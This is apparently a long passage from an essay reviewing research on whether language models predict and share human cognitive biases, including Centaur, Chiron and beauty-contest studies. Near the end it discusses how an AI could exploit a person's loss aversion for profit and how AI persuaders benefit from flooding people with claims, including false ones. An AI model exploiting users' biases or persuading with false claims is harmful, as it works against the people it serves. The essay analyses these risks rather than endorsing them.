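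These predictions were strongly correlated with the real effects, and about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. GPT-4 did well even on experiments that nobody had published or posted online when its training data ended, so it can't simply have memorized the results. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of combined expert forecasts.

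GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A high correlation doesn't rule this out. If three messages change people's answers by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect, although every prediction is three times the actual change. Pilli and Nallur found a similar exaggeration in GPT-4.1.

A model could rank messages by persuasiveness well and still predict people's choices about gambles badly. A researcher choosing the most persuasive of several messages needs only their order, which doesn't change if an error affects every prediction equally. To predict whether most people will accept a particular bet, a model must estimate accurately how strongly they dislike losses. A model that overestimated this would predict that people refuse bets they would accept. Comparing models with human forecasters is also a less demanding test than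 it seems, because people are poor at predicting each other's biases.

### Predicting how far others think ahead

In some situations, people's choices depend on what they expect others to choose. Economists study this with a game called the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100. The winner is the player whose number is closest to some fraction of the average, often two-thirds. If the other players picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 33. But players who expect others to guess 33 should choose 22, and players who expect 22 should choose about 15. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of everyone else, they will all choose 0.

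Real players usually choose numbers far above zero, according to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025). A common explanation is that people take only a few of these steps. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) scores models using a version of this explanation in which each player believes that everyone else takes exactly one step fewer.

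A model that overestimated human players' reasoning would choose too low a number. Suppose the average guess, including the model's, is about 36, so the target is about 24. A guess of 0 would be right if every player were perfectly rational, but here it would lose to a guess of 20. A guess can be too low only with three or more players. With two, the lower number always wins, so a player can choose 0 without predicting anything about the opponent.

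Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi (2026), in *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest*, had models of different sizes play the contest over several rounds. Larger models tended to play more strategically and were better at predicting their opponents' moves. Repeated play makes prediction easier because players can see from each round how far ahead the others are thinking. An assistant meeting a new user would have to make its first prediction without evidence from earlier rounds.

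According to the title of the 2025 paper, humans expect language models to be rational opponents. That expectation gives them a reason to guess lower than usual in this game, so a model that had learned only from games between people could misjudge how people would play against it.

### Whether more capable models predict people worse

Liu and colleagues' results give only mixed support to the idea that models might become less like people, and so worse at predicting them, as they get better at reasoning. The larger Llama 3 model's predictions were closer to both expected value and people's real choices than the smaller model's were. GPT-4o's predictions were slightly closer to expected value than GPT-4 Turbo's, but slightly further from people's choices.

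Newer models have also given conflicting results. In Pilli and Nallur's study, when the researchers told the models only that they were participants, GPT-5 was right about the presence of a bias in 4 of the 12 cases, compared with 9 for GPT-4.1. When the researchers told the models to be biased, GPT-5's score rose to 8 and GPT-4.1's fell to 7. GPT-5 could apparently produce more of the human pattern than it did by default. In Zhang and Ma's study, the newest DeepSeek model reproduced the most human biases.

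*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for a decline. The researchers asked more than 450 people to judge 121 two-player games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe, before playing them. About 20 people estimated the likely result of each game, which shows whether they thought it was fair. Models made the same estimates, and for 78 of the games the researchers could also calculate the approximate result of perfect play by both players.

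They measured agreement with R², which is 1 when two sets of judgments line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement with perfect play was 0.50 for o1, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5, compared with 0.62 for people. The models' agreement with people's judgments rose up to o3 and then fell with GPT-5. This pattern is expected if models go from worse than people to better, because their judgments would first approach people's and then move past them.

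But these were the models' own judgments of the games, so GPT-5's could have differed from novices' even if it could predict what novices would say. A more relevant result from Collins and colleagues is that they could instruct o3 to come closer to perfect play but found it harder to get GPT-5 to imitate novices. If this difficulty persists in later models, a stronger player may be a worse model of a weak one unless it has additional training or information.

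Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *COGGYM*, which used a much larger collection of experiments. They gave 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, the materials from 258 psychology experiments. Larger models agreed with people more closely, whether the experiments used text, images or video. Among the models with published sizes, release date made no consistent difference once the researchers accounted for size. The best model reached an R² of 0.59 on the text experiments, far below the 0.93 they estimated for agreement between groups of people.

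Wu and colleagues also checked whether models disagreed with people because the models had become better at the tasks. They found no sign of this, but only 11 of the experiments had reported accuracy. People were right 79% of the time on those experiments and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model agreed more closely with people on the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs.

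Those 11 experiments can't show what happens once a model clearly outperforms people. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that people do well, and on such tasks a weaker model will become more like people by making fewer mistakes. Most of the other experiments, on subjects such as blame and moral judgment, have no correct answers, so a model can't outperform people on them. *COGGYM* and the study of games are therefore compatible, because better reasoning can bring a model closer to people where they reason well and move its own answers further from theirs where they reason badly.

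In chess, the strongest version of Stockfish tested predicted human moves better than the weaker versions did, but not as well as Maia, which was trained on human games. A more capable system is not necessarily worse at predicting people, but greater capability does not make up for a lack of training on human behavior.

Better instructions can make up for some of this. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with the results of 15 studies of people. In one of these studies, people who started with a $10 anonymous gift card tended to keep it when offered a $12 traceable card, while people who started with the traceable card tended to keep that one. This is much like the endowment effect with mugs.

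The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer and larger models did not reliably do better. Even these scores are somewhat inflated, because on the tests of behaviour a model gets 50 even if its simulated people don't respond to the experiment at all. But the scores improved when the researchers told the models to decide as people with limited attention and imperfect reasoning, who weigh the loss of privacy against the benefits they expect. Some combinations of model and instructions scored above 95 on individual tests of behaviour. Unlike an order to be "highly susceptible" to a list of biases, these instructions described how people might reach a decision, including the good reasons they might have for it.

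## Models fine-tuned on human choices and what their internal states show

A language model following instructions can draw only on what it has already learned, mostly from text, and text is an unreliable record of how people choose. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. They can use records of real choices for this, much as Maia's developers trained it on real chess moves.

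### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text, with more than 10 million choices made by 60,092 people. Each transcript gives the instructions, what the person saw and which key they pressed. In one simplified example, lottery N offers an 80% chance of 4 points, lottery U offers 3 points for certain, and the person chooses U. Lottery N has the higher expected value, 3.2 points, so a model that learns to predict this choice learns to reproduce a human preference for certainty.

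The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters. They left these parameters unchanged and added small sets of new ones, called adapters, which alter the model's calculations at each layer and total only 0.15% of Llama's parameter count. They trained the adapters to raise the probability that the model gave to the key each person had pressed, without scoring its predictions of the rest of the transcript. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

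Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to a person's actual choice, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The next table converts the models' average scores back into probabilities. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for gambles.

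| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in experiments from the training data | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A slot-machine task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions based on a law school admission test | 19% | 15% | none tested |

Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had one. The last three tests were not part of its training. Psych-101 contained no logic studies. Fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions on logic problems, but Centaur still gave a low probability to most of the answers people chose.

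Centaur also reproduced a limit on people's ability to predict others. In one experiment, participants guessed how either people or an artificial player would act in simple economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people but only 35% of the time about the artificial player, and the original participants had shown the same pattern. This is a success for a psychologist, but an assistant that needs to know what someone will do has little use for an imitation of people's guesses about each other, which contain systematic errors.

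Another of the researchers' results suggests that a short, explicit theory can sometimes predict people as well as Centaur. In a small experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. The explanation was that people counted the positive ratings and used the best expert's opinion to break ties. This rule missed some choices that Centaur predicted correctly, in which people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies fitted the data about as well as Centaur. Although the researchers needed Centaur to find this revised rule, anyone can now apply it without imitating the participants.

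### Whether Centaur learned the tasks or people's habits

According to Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. For example, if someone has pressed the same key five times in a row, they may be likely to press it again, whatever the task is. Centaur could beat the cognitive models even when Xie and Zhu removed the task from its input. When they removed the earlier choices instead, it did worse than the cognitive models on other tasks. An assistant meeting a new user would have no earlier choices to use.

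Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. They changed the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what people saw and did. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur carried on predicting people's choices, and again beat the cognitive models on all four.
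- They removed everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. Their second test is weaker evidence than it looks. The transcripts showed people pressing other keys after the order to press J, so a model that understood the order should still have predicted that they would keep ignoring it. The third test is harder to explain away, because a bare list of letters contains no task to understand. It also counts against the cognitive models, which did worse than Centaur despite having all the details of the experiments. All three changes made Centaur's predictions significantly worse, so it did use those details when it had them.

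Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like that person from start to finish. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap after 50 rounds. A program that always predicts that a player will repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds. But if it plays the game by the same rule, it will keep choosing the same option after the swap.

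Centaur had a similar problem. It predicted the choices of simulated players in this game better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it responded to the swap less than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched. The simulated players followed a standard learning formula, so this part of the study compares Centaur with a theory of human learning, not directly with people.

Namazova and colleagues did use human data for a second game, in which people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur failed to reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in the same game and scored similarly, averaging 54.1 points to people's 52.8. The two groups used different measures, and Centaur could match people's scores while making different decisions.

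In a third task, which was not in Centaur's training data, people sort cards by an unstated rule and have to notice when it changes. They sometimes stick to the old rule or abandon the right one too soon. Centaur made the same two mistakes, but much more often than people did, just as the prompted models exaggerated framing effects.

Namazova and colleagues also point out that the original comparison disadvantaged the older models. Psychologists normally fit a cognitive model to some of a person's choices and test it on the rest, but Binz and colleagues fitted the models to some people and tested them on others.

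Inferring someone's intentions also involves knowing what they are likely to aim for. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares 175 people with five models, including Centaur and GPT-5, in an alchemy game where players choose which of six potions to try to make and then search for the recipe. The people explored gradually and differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were very similar. Centaur often needed several tries to give a valid answer, so the game's format may have caused part of its difficulty.

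Centaur's developers do not seem to have published a reply to these criticisms. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the wider project but enough to "shift the burden of proof."

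Other critics accept that Centaur predicts people well but deny that it explains how they think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would work on almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not people produced the data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also argues that human-like answers do not establish human-like thought. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

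These objections matter a great deal if Centaur is meant as a theory of the mind. If they are right, they also weaken the claim that predicting biased people requires a mind that works like theirs, because Centaur gives a fairly high probability to many biased choices and would be doing so without human thought processes. Someone who believes that understanding requires similarity can reply that Centaur doesn't understand people, and its dependence on their earlier choices partly supports that reply.

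### Predicting individuals and whole populations

Psych-101 doesn't record which participants took part in more than one experiment, so Centaur could not learn whether someone who takes risks in one task also takes them in another. To test this, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026, *Cross-Centaur*) recorded 261,551 decisions by 591 people. Each person did tasks from two of four categories: learning from rewards, weighing risks or delays, finding patterns, and dealing with other people. They then trained a model, also called Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another.

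Cross-Centaur did better than every other model in the comparison, but often by a small margin. For tasks involving risks or delays, when the evidence about the person came from a different category, the models gave these average probabilities to people's actual choices:

| Model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cross-Centaur | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, without fine-tuning | 48% |
| Centaur | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning before it answered | 39% |

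Centaur did worse here than an ordinary language model, even though its training data included many gambles. Training on what people do in general evidently didn't teach it to adjust to a particular person. Qwen's predictions also got worse when it reasoned first. That fits the finding that chain of thought pushes predictions towards what a rational person would do, but overconfidence alone would also lower the score.

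Asano and colleagues checked that Cross-Centaur was using information about the right person. Its advantage depended on matching each person with their own earlier choices, and a general description of the task was not enough. So the model learned a little about individuals.

Chiron (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*) draws on much broader data. Its developers combined questionnaires, essays, social media posts and published experimental results, totalling 288,307 records of people and about 1.4 million decisions. They trained one model to estimate traits such as anxiety, predict how a particular person would answer new questions, and simulate the range of answers a group would give.

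The simulations address a common fault in language models, which tend to simulate participants who are too alike. Psychologists often measure an experiment's effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If a message raises people's average rating by 1 point and ratings have a spread of 2 points, d is 0.5. A model that predicts the same rise but a spread of only 0.5 points will get a d of 2, four times too large.

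Participants' full answers are rarely public, so Ye and colleagues constructed artificial participants whose answers matched the published averages, spreads and effects of 63 studies. After training on these, Chiron predicted effects from studies it had not seen with an average error of 0.224 in Cohen's d. The general language models it was compared with had average errors between 1.254 and 3.895. Much of the improvement may come from restoring the natural variety in people's answers. Chiron's remaining error is about the size of what psychologists usually call a small effect, and the test covered only 25 effects from eight studies.

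Chiron's gains were smaller for individuals. It predicted their answers correctly 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.3 to 41.8% for the general models.

The results for Cross-Centaur and Chiron come from their own developers. Both teams tested their models on people left out of the training data, but so did Centaur's developers, and other researchers later found the problems with repeated choices and independent play. Ye and colleagues have released Chiron and its data, so others can run similar checks on it.

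### What happens to the correct answer

A model trained to predict that people will choose a guaranteed 3 points over an 80% chance of 4 could still represent the gamble's higher expected value and report it when asked. It would then only reproduce the bias in its predictions. If it had lost the ability to report the higher value, it would share the bias for practical purposes, since anyone who asked it for advice would get the biased answer.

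Binz and colleagues built Centaur by adding adapters to Llama without changing its own parameters, so switching off the adapters restores the original model exactly. A financial adviser could use the model with adapters to forecast what a client will do, and without them to work out what to recommend. This would be close to the separate model of people that Yudkowsky imagined, and it would need very little extra storage because the two modes would share everything except the adapters. This simple safeguard wouldn't remove any biases Llama already had, but it would stop the fine-tuning from adding to them in the recommendations.

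There is less evidence about what Centaur does with the adapters on. Binz and colleagues report that its scores on standard tests of ability stayed stable after fine-tuning and rose on some of them, while its scores on ten measures of behaviour moved closer to people's. These results suggest that the model kept most of its abilities while its choices became more human. But standard tests of ability mostly don't include wrong answers that people prefer to the right one.

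A direct test would show Centaur the same gambles twice, asking once which option a participant chose and once which has the higher expected value. If fine-tuning affected only its predictions of people, its answers to the second question should be as accurate as Llama's. Nobody seems to have published such a test. There is some reason to expect less accurate answers, because when Liu and Ding instructed Centaur to press J, it kept predicting people's choices instead. However, their transcripts still contained people's choices, which a fair test would leave out.

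*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) compares how quickly fine-tuning suppresses a model's earlier behaviour with how quickly it damages the internal features that supported that behaviour. The behaviour changed early, when the features had changed little, and the features deteriorated only after much longer training. A fine-tuned model might therefore give the biased answer every time while still containing the information needed for the correct one. That information would help developers who wanted to recover the correct answer, but not a user who had only the model's reply.

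### A network trained only on arithmetic

Centaur began as a model of human writing, so its success can't show whether a system needs human text to predict human choices. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model without any human text. (Intertemporal choices are between rewards at different times.) The model, Arithmetic-GPT, had 10 million parameters and was trained on computer-generated arithmetic. Its vocabulary had only 320 items, mainly whole numbers up to 300 and symbols such as plus and times.

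The sums included the kind people would need to choose rationally, such as 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 for the $6 and $5 coin bet. A network that has only learned to complete sums has no preference between options, so it can't predict a choice by itself. Researchers have to record its internal activity as it processes the sums for each option and fit a separate statistical model that links this activity to what people chose. Zhu and colleagues found that the activity helped predict human choices about both risk and delay.

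This is good evidence that a system doesn't need human experience, or even human language, to form internal states that are useful for predicting biased choices. Perhaps a network that learns arithmetic from examples represents some numbers more precisely than others, and people may do something similar. If so, the network and people would have developed similar distortions in different ways. Or the network's activity may contain a lot of detail about the amounts and probabilities, which the statistical model learned to combine from human data. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one helps to distinguish these explanations, because an untrained network also passes on information about its input.

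Either way, human data entered at the last step, so Arithmetic-GPT reduces what a predictor must learn from people but doesn't remove the need for records of their choices. The designer also decides which sums to include, and if these use prices and probabilities that people commonly meet, the network would learn something about human life even without words. The network never bets, so it doesn't share people's aversion to losing, however well its activity predicts which bets they refuse.

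### Probing and intervention

A probe is a simple classifier, like the one that read players' skill from the internal activity of Karvonen's chess model. If a probe works on new examples, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe might detect that a story is set in winter even if the season has no effect on the model's answer.

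To test whether a network uses the information its activity seems to carry, researchers change that activity and see whether the output changes as expected. In Karvonen's experiment, making the model play better was stronger evidence that it used the information than making it play worse.

Asano and colleagues probed Cross-Centaur and found that its internal activity contained information about people's tendencies that carried over from one task to another. Matching people with their own choices showed that the model used this kind of information, but didn't show which part of its activity carried it. Binz and colleagues used a similar method to compare Centaur with human brains. Centaur's activity predicted brain scans of people playing one of the games better than Llama's did. For people reading sentences, the correlation was only 0.007 higher with Centaur than with Llama. Such a statistical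 link doesn't show that the model and the brain perform the same calculation.

Probes can also test whether a language model keeps another person's belief separate from what the model treats as true. Suppose Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and her brother moves them to a bag. Anna still thinks they are in the drawer. If the model tracks both the real location and Anna's belief, one probe should be able to read the location and another the belief. The test also needs stories in which Anna sees the move, because otherwise the belief probe could succeed just by reading where the keys used to be.

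Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang found in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) that simple probes could read from a model's internal activity whether a belief was true from a character's point of view and from that of someone who knew the whole story. When they altered this activity, the model's performance on questions about characters' beliefs changed greatly, which is evidence that the model uses this information to answer them.

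This counts against the idea that a language model can only project its own knowledge onto others. However, Anna is wrong only because she lacks information, while a friend who refuses the coin bet knows all the facts about it. A model could be good at distinguishing its own beliefs from someone else's and still be unable to distinguish two ways of weighing the same facts.

Researchers could use the same methods to study loss aversion. They would look for activity in the model that tracks how heavily a particular person weighs losses, then increase it and ask the model whether she would take a bet and whether the model itself would. If only the prediction about her changed, the model would be representing her loss aversion separately from its own choices. If the model also began to refuse good bets itself, the same internal state would be affecting both the prediction and the model's own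 choices.

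## Arguments about what follows for human-level AI

Experiments of this kind on today's models can't show whether an AI that matched people in most areas could lack their biases. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that general intelligence can exist without biases. If she is right, such an AI would probably have biases like ours.

### Mitchell's argument that intelligence comes as a whole

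In a 2019 newspaper article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell replied to Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warn that a machine far more intelligent than people could do great harm by pursuing the wrong goal. Russell imagines a climate control system that has to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thinks such a machine is unlikely, because it would have to surpass people in wisdom and social skill yet lack the common sense to see what was wrong with its plan.

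Mitchell sees human intelligence as a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires and a sense of self. In her view, it evolved largely so that people could live in groups, and the biases we regard as defects may be part of what makes us generally intelligent, though she says of this link, "I can't prove it". If she is right, a machine with general intelligence would develop its goals along with its common sense and values by being part of human society, and these would restrain it.

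She also uses Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 question of whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast, which he answered "perhaps not". Your neurons carry out very complicated calculations, but you can't load your grocery bill into them to add it up. Language models fit this description quite well. The computer that runs one does billions of exact sums a second, but the model can't directly use the computer's circuits to answer a sum in a prompt. But it can pass the sum to a calculator program, as a person would. A model with a human-like dislike of the $6 and $5 coin bet could likewise have a calculator work out the expected value, so it wouldn't have to act on its bias.

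Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, added evidence from research on embodied cognition, the idea that thinking depends on the body. The brain's systems for thought are closely linked to those for sensing and movement, and many abstract concepts seem to build on physical ones. She argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can be separated from emotions and cultural biases. She is more cautious in her conclusion, where she lists how far biases, emotions, goals and bodies can be disentangled as an open question.

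### How far the argument reaches

Mitchell's evidence comes from humans, who are only one example of general intelligence. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) argues that many other kinds are possible. It traces human biases partly to the way brains work. In lateral inhibition, for example, active nerve cells dampen their neighbours, which exaggerates differences. This helps with seeing and moving, but can distort judgments that require exact weighing. The paper traces other biases to habits that suited small groups of hunter-gatherers. A machine with a different structure and history should have different strengths and weaknesses.

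Mitchell's argument is quite persuasive about desires, since a mind that wanted nothing would have no reason to do anything, but it is much less persuasive about particular biases. Around half the people in Chapman and Snowberg's surveys were loss tolerant, and nobody would say that they lacked general intelligence. Mitchell could answer that these people have other biases, and that general intelligence requires some biases but no particular one. That may be true, but then a machine could meet the requirement with biases quite unlike ours.

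Another reply is that Mitchell may be right about what a human-level machine would be like but wrong to find that reassuring. Early descriptions of AI as purely rational were probably misguided, and advanced systems may well have common sense, cultural biases and something like emotions. But sociopaths have all of these, and few people would want to give a sociopath superhuman intelligence.

### What recent language models show

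In 2021, Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the things that are easy for people and hardest for machines. Language models have since become very good at it, which makes them a better test of her argument than chess engines. If intelligence comes with human biases, more capable models should show most of those biases together.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four companies, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 30 questions about management decisions, with and without a feature that biases people, such as an irrelevant number. The score is the change in a model's average answer divided by the length of the answer scale. A positive score means the answer moved in the same direction as people's answers do. A score of 0.163 means a shift of about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale.

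| Bias | Average score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Human direction in all seven models |
| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite direction in all seven |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Opposite direction in all seven, but very uneven across questions |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | −0.139 | Opposite direction in all seven, but not statistically reliable |
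| Sunk cost | −0.070 | Opposite direction in all seven, but not statistically reliable |
| Availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) | −0.035 | No clear effect |

Each bias was tested with only five questions, so only the results for anchoring and framing are unlikely to be due to chance. Those two results are enough to show that a model can have one human bias without another. The models with negative scores were not free of bias either, because they were still sensitive to something that shouldn't matter. Loss aversion may be an exception, because Kraishan suggests that a system maximizing expected value would also have scored below zero on the loss aversion questions.

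Reasoning for longer improves models' results in mathematics and programming, but it didn't reliably reduce any of the biases. The best test used Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reasoning Kraishan could vary from none to an average of about 620 tokens (short pieces of text). The model's overall susceptibility to the biases stayed about the same. Anchoring may be weaker in the strongest mathematical systems of 2026, which Kraishan didn't test.

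Korteling and colleagues attribute anchoring to the properties of biological neural networks. Language models also anchor, which complicates that explanation. They may have learned this from human text, or artificial networks may share a relevant property with brains, such as a tendency to associate things that appear together. Korteling and colleagues also attribute confirmation bias and availability to biological neural networks, but the models did not show these biases in the same direction as humans.

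Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) found the opposite framing effect in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They gave six mostly older models versions of the disease problem and similar dilemmas, and had them answer with a single letter and no reasoning. All six chose the safe option less often, by 27 to 79 percentage points, when the wording described losses rather than gains. GPT-4.1 chose it 100% of the time when the wording described gains and 38% when it described losses. The effect ran in opposite directions in the two studies even for models from the same family, Qwen3, so its direction must depend on the task as well as the model.

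The effect also changed when the models could first read four short cards about the options. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, which may explain some of GPT-4.1's improvement. Chandramouli and Gernand also report that an earlier comparison of 20 models found framing effects in conversational models but not in reasoning models.

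A bias that appears in one task and reverses in another doesn't look like an inseparable part of intelligence. Mitchell could reply that none of these models has general intelligence in her sense. The models also all learned from human writing, so the fact that they share some biases with people doesn't show that intelligence requires those biases.

### Errors that come from limited resources

There is a more general reason to expect biases in machines. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that three limits shape human thinking. People have only a lifetime to learn in, a single brain to think with, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. They therefore rely on shortcuts, which work well overall but lead to errors. This explains why psychologists can find people disappointingly irrational while computer scientists are impressed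 by the range of problems people can solve.

Griffiths and Falk Lieder study this trade-off under the name of resource-rational analysis. The classic theory of rational choice tells an agent to take the action with the highest expected value. The resource-rational version also counts the cost of working out which action that is. The agent should choose the way of thinking, c, that maximizes

max_a E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c)

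where E_c[u(x) | a] is how good the outcome x of action a can be expected to be, according to the estimate that c produces.

Suppose someone often meets bets like the $6 and $5 coin toss. A rule of refusing any bet that could lose money takes no effort to apply and earns nothing. Working out the expected value would earn them 50 cents a bet on average, but if they would pay $1 to avoid that effort, they end up 50 cents worse off than if they had used the rule. Using the rule will look like loss aversion to anyone who ignores the effort. A computer can do the same calculation for a tiny fraction of a cent, so this reason for using the rule doesn't apply to it.

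No finite machine can consider everything, so on hard enough problems a computer will need shortcuts too. Its shortcuts will fail in different cases from people's because its limits are different. Griffiths compares two ways of solving a Rubik's cube. Fast human solvers memorize a few hundred sequences at most, work towards subgoals such as completing one side, and take around 50 moves. Computers have found a solution of 20 moves or fewer for every starting position, but storing them takes a gigantic table. Go experts similarly found some AI systems' moves alien, because the moves served no recognizable subgoal and only slightly improved the chance of winning much later.

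Mitchell herself describes errors that only machines make. Neural networks can learn accidental patterns in their training data and give the right answers for the wrong reasons until those patterns no longer hold. Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a network misidentify it. These errors are systematic and come from the way the network learned.

Machines should resemble people more closely where they face the same limits. One of Griffiths's examples is a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth. Another is software that has to adapt quickly to a new user, as the assistant that books travel or manages money must. The assistant may have learned from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, but it has seen this user make only a few choices. To learn quickly from so little, it needs a good "inductive bias", which is any influence on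 its conclusions other than the data. The assumption that many people dislike losses would be a useful one, though an inductive bias about other people is not a cognitive bias.

An AI can be more useful if its errors differ from those of the person it works with. If a person and a machine each get 10% of decisions wrong independently, both will be wrong about only 1% of them. If the machine shares the person's biases and makes exactly the same mistakes, both will be wrong about 10%, and neither will notice. Korteling and colleagues recommend building machines that make up for human weaknesses instead of copying them, but they accept that people may need training to work with a machine whose biases differ from theirs.

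### Correcting a bias and exploiting it

A system can use information about someone's biases to serve that person or take advantage of them. If it knows that the woman who refuses the coin bet counts losses double, it can avoid wrongly concluding that she thinks the coin is unfair. It could also tell her that she would probably come out ahead over a hundred tosses, and let her decide.

Now suppose she already holds the bet and can't cancel it for free. She values it at −2, and a fee of $1 also feels like −2 to her, so she would pay up to $1 to get rid of a bet worth 50 cents on average. A system could charge her 99 cents to take over the bet and gain about $1.49 at her expense.

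A system that shared her loss aversion wouldn't make this offer, because it would want at least $1.33 to take over the bet. This is a small point in favour of shared biases. But the system would be useless for advising her about losses, and it could still exploit any bias it didn't share.

Exploiting the woman is in one respect easier than helping her, because a system only has to predict what she will pay. To correct for her bias, it also needs the normative assumption that refusing the bet is a mistake, and by the planner-reward theorem it can't infer this from her behaviour alone. Better prediction therefore makes exploitation more effective, but it helps her only if that assumption is sound.

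### Whether persuasive AI exploits biases

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of human and AI persuaders, might seem to show that exploitation is already happening. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, participants chatted by text with either a person or a language model, without being told which. In three of the experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

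AI moved people's opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

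The researchers attribute AI's advantage in changing opinions mainly to how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The restriction cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

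Hackenburg and colleagues give several possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. It would be fairly reasonable to change one's mind in either case. Alternatively, people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, a mental shortcut that a persuader could exploit. The data can't distinguish these explanations, so the study doesn't show that AI persuaded people by exploiting biases.

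It does reveal a weakness that a persuader could exploit. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. A system could benefit from this weakness without having a model of it, simply by making many claims. The models were instructed to give information, not to look for biases. Participants in the donation experiment did rate AI higher than the fundraisers on techniques such as escalating commitment. But they rated it higher on all seven techniques in the questionnaire, which may only mean they found it convincing.

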